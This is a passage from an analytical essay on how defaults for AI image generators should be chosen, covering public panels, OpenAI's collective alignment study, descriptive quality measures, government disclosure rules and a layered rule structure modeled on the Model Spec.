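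OpenAI has tried something like this for text. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. A language model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the suggested changes, postponed others, and rejected the rest.

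The exercise shows that a company can consult the public about defaults at a reasonable scale. But OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the final decisions through its internal review, without checking its proposals with the participants. Everyone on the panel could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. The 80% may also be too high, since OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

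A panel on image defaults should compare whole sets of pictures, because a vote on single pictures would give every nurse the majority's preferred age. Members could look at three sets of 20 pictures of nurses and choose the set a model should produce for people who don't mention age. Comparing sets also avoids much of the averaging problem that worried Krea, because a set can contain both grainy snapshots and studio portraits.

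It would be worth asking each member twice, once as someone who needs a picture and once as someone who will see other people's, because the answers may well differ. The panel should also include extra members from the groups that the current defaults leave out. A group that makes up 2% of the population would otherwise have only 20 members in a panel of 1,000, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points on their views.

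OpenAI concedes that "no single default will satisfy everyone" and suggests that later work could define several defaults for people with different values. This approach would work well for image generators. A panel could approve three or four starting styles, and a new user could pick one in a few seconds.

### Several measures in place of one score

After auditing the LAION predictor, Taylor and colleagues concluded that any single number for aesthetic quality will be deeply flawed, so they doubt that a fairer predictor would solve the problem. They recommend measures that describe a picture without grading it. For instance, a program might report how photorealistic a picture is without treating more realism as an improvement.

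The contest photographs used to train the LAION predictor came with labels for 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure, but the predictor did not use them. A developer could use labels like these to measure which styles or visual cultures its model favours and tell artists, who could then choose a model accordingly.

Taylor and colleagues recognize that companies might resist, because a firm that wants to call its model the best gains little from a report that different models suit different purposes. The proposal also has a gap, because describing models doesn't determine what their defaults should be. Somebody still has to decide how photorealistic a picture of an unspecified nurse should be. But with separate measures, the developer has to set each one knowingly instead of leaving the same decisions hidden in the weights of a single score.

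Taylor and colleagues warn people who want better representation that being included in the training data can also do harm. The independent artists and photographers whose pictures score highly with LAION's predictor didn't agree to help build a product that may take their work. Taylor and colleagues also expect that favouring pictures of women in training could make sexual deepfakes worse. While they were writing, thousands of men were using Grok, the AI system on the social network X, to make and share sexual images of women and girls without their consent.

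They didn't test this link, and they note that nobody outside the company knows whether Grok's developers used LAION's pictures or predictor. The warning still matters when a developer changes a default. To show more older or heavier women, the developer could first give more weight to pictures it already has the right to use, or reword vague prompts. Collecting millions more photographs of such women without asking them would fix the default in a way that harms them.

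### Public authorities

A government can claim to act for people who see the pictures but have no say in making them. France and Norway relied on roughly this reasoning when they required labels on pictures of retouched bodies. Companies have little reason to consider these people's interests, and a panel can only advise.

The obvious danger of letting a government set the defaults is that it would impose its own taste. One government could require that women be shown in modest clothing. Another could require that a typical citizen be shown as a member of the ethnic majority. Even a well-meaning rule would be designed for one country's population, while many image models are used worldwide. In the United States, a law dictating how companies portray people would also likely face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

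A government can avoid most of this by regulating how defaults work and not their content. It could require developers to publish their defaults, or to ensure that a request for a 60-year-old succeeds about as often as a request for a 25-year-old. Neither rule requires an official to decide how old a nurse should look. Regulators would still have to choose which attributes to cover, and a sensible place to start is with those that discrimination law already protects, such as age, sex, race and disability.

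### Dividing the decisions

Choosing the default involves several decisions, so no single claimant needs to make them all. OpenAI's rules for its models are a useful pattern. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither businesses nor users can override, from defaults, which it calls "overridable starting points".

The 2025 Model Spec also distinguished defaults by how easily they can be overridden. Context alone can override the weaker ones, called guidelines. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, the guideline against swearing no longer applies. Stronger defaults hold until somebody explicitly asks for something else. Personalisation can change only the guidelines. OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its 29 October notice, reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the new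 version adjusts some defaults, drops most of the detailed guidance on style and adds guidance on personalisation.

Whatever the current wording, the distinction works well for pictures. Age, build and surroundings should be guidelines, so that "a nurse with 35 years' experience" produces an older nurse even though the prompt gives no age. Not sexualising people should be a stronger default. "A woman at the beach" justifies a swimsuit but not a suggestive pose, and neither the user's history nor a business's general preference for glamour should count as a request for one. Hard rules should prohibit sexual pictures of children.

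| Decision | Who should make it | What should constrain them |
|---|---|---|
| The starting default | The developer, with advice from a representative panel; a business for its own product | A written target, and published reasons for rejecting the panel's advice |
| Whether to override it | The user | Hard rules, and features a business has openly fixed for a stated purpose |
| Limits, such as not sexualising people unasked | The developer, above a minimum set by law | Limits on content shouldn't become a way to enforce taste |
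| What to disclose | Public authorities | The same measurements for every large provider |

The developer gets the first decision mainly because it has to implement the result, and because a panel's answer may be impossible to implement or have side effects. Small developers can't afford a panel of 1,000 people, but they could adopt the findings of someone else's. A business that changes the default should become responsible for publishing it, since the original developer can't know what every customer has changed.

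This division will cause conflicts. A children's publisher may want a stricter limit on revealing clothes than the developer does, and can reasonably set one in its own app. A fashion company may want a looser limit, but it should then have to request each sexualised picture explicitly, which leaves a record of who asked. Harder cases arise when a developer presents a taste as a limit, for example by blocking wounds, scars or angry faces as unsafe. Guo and colleagues complain that earlier safety research labelled pictures as violence or self-harm just because they showed negative emotions. A developer that blocks a kind of picture should therefore have to name the harm it prevents, and ugliness shouldn't count as a harm.

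Users' right to override the defaults is of little use if the model can't draw what they ask for, so the developer should treat a low rate of successful overrides as a fault to repair.
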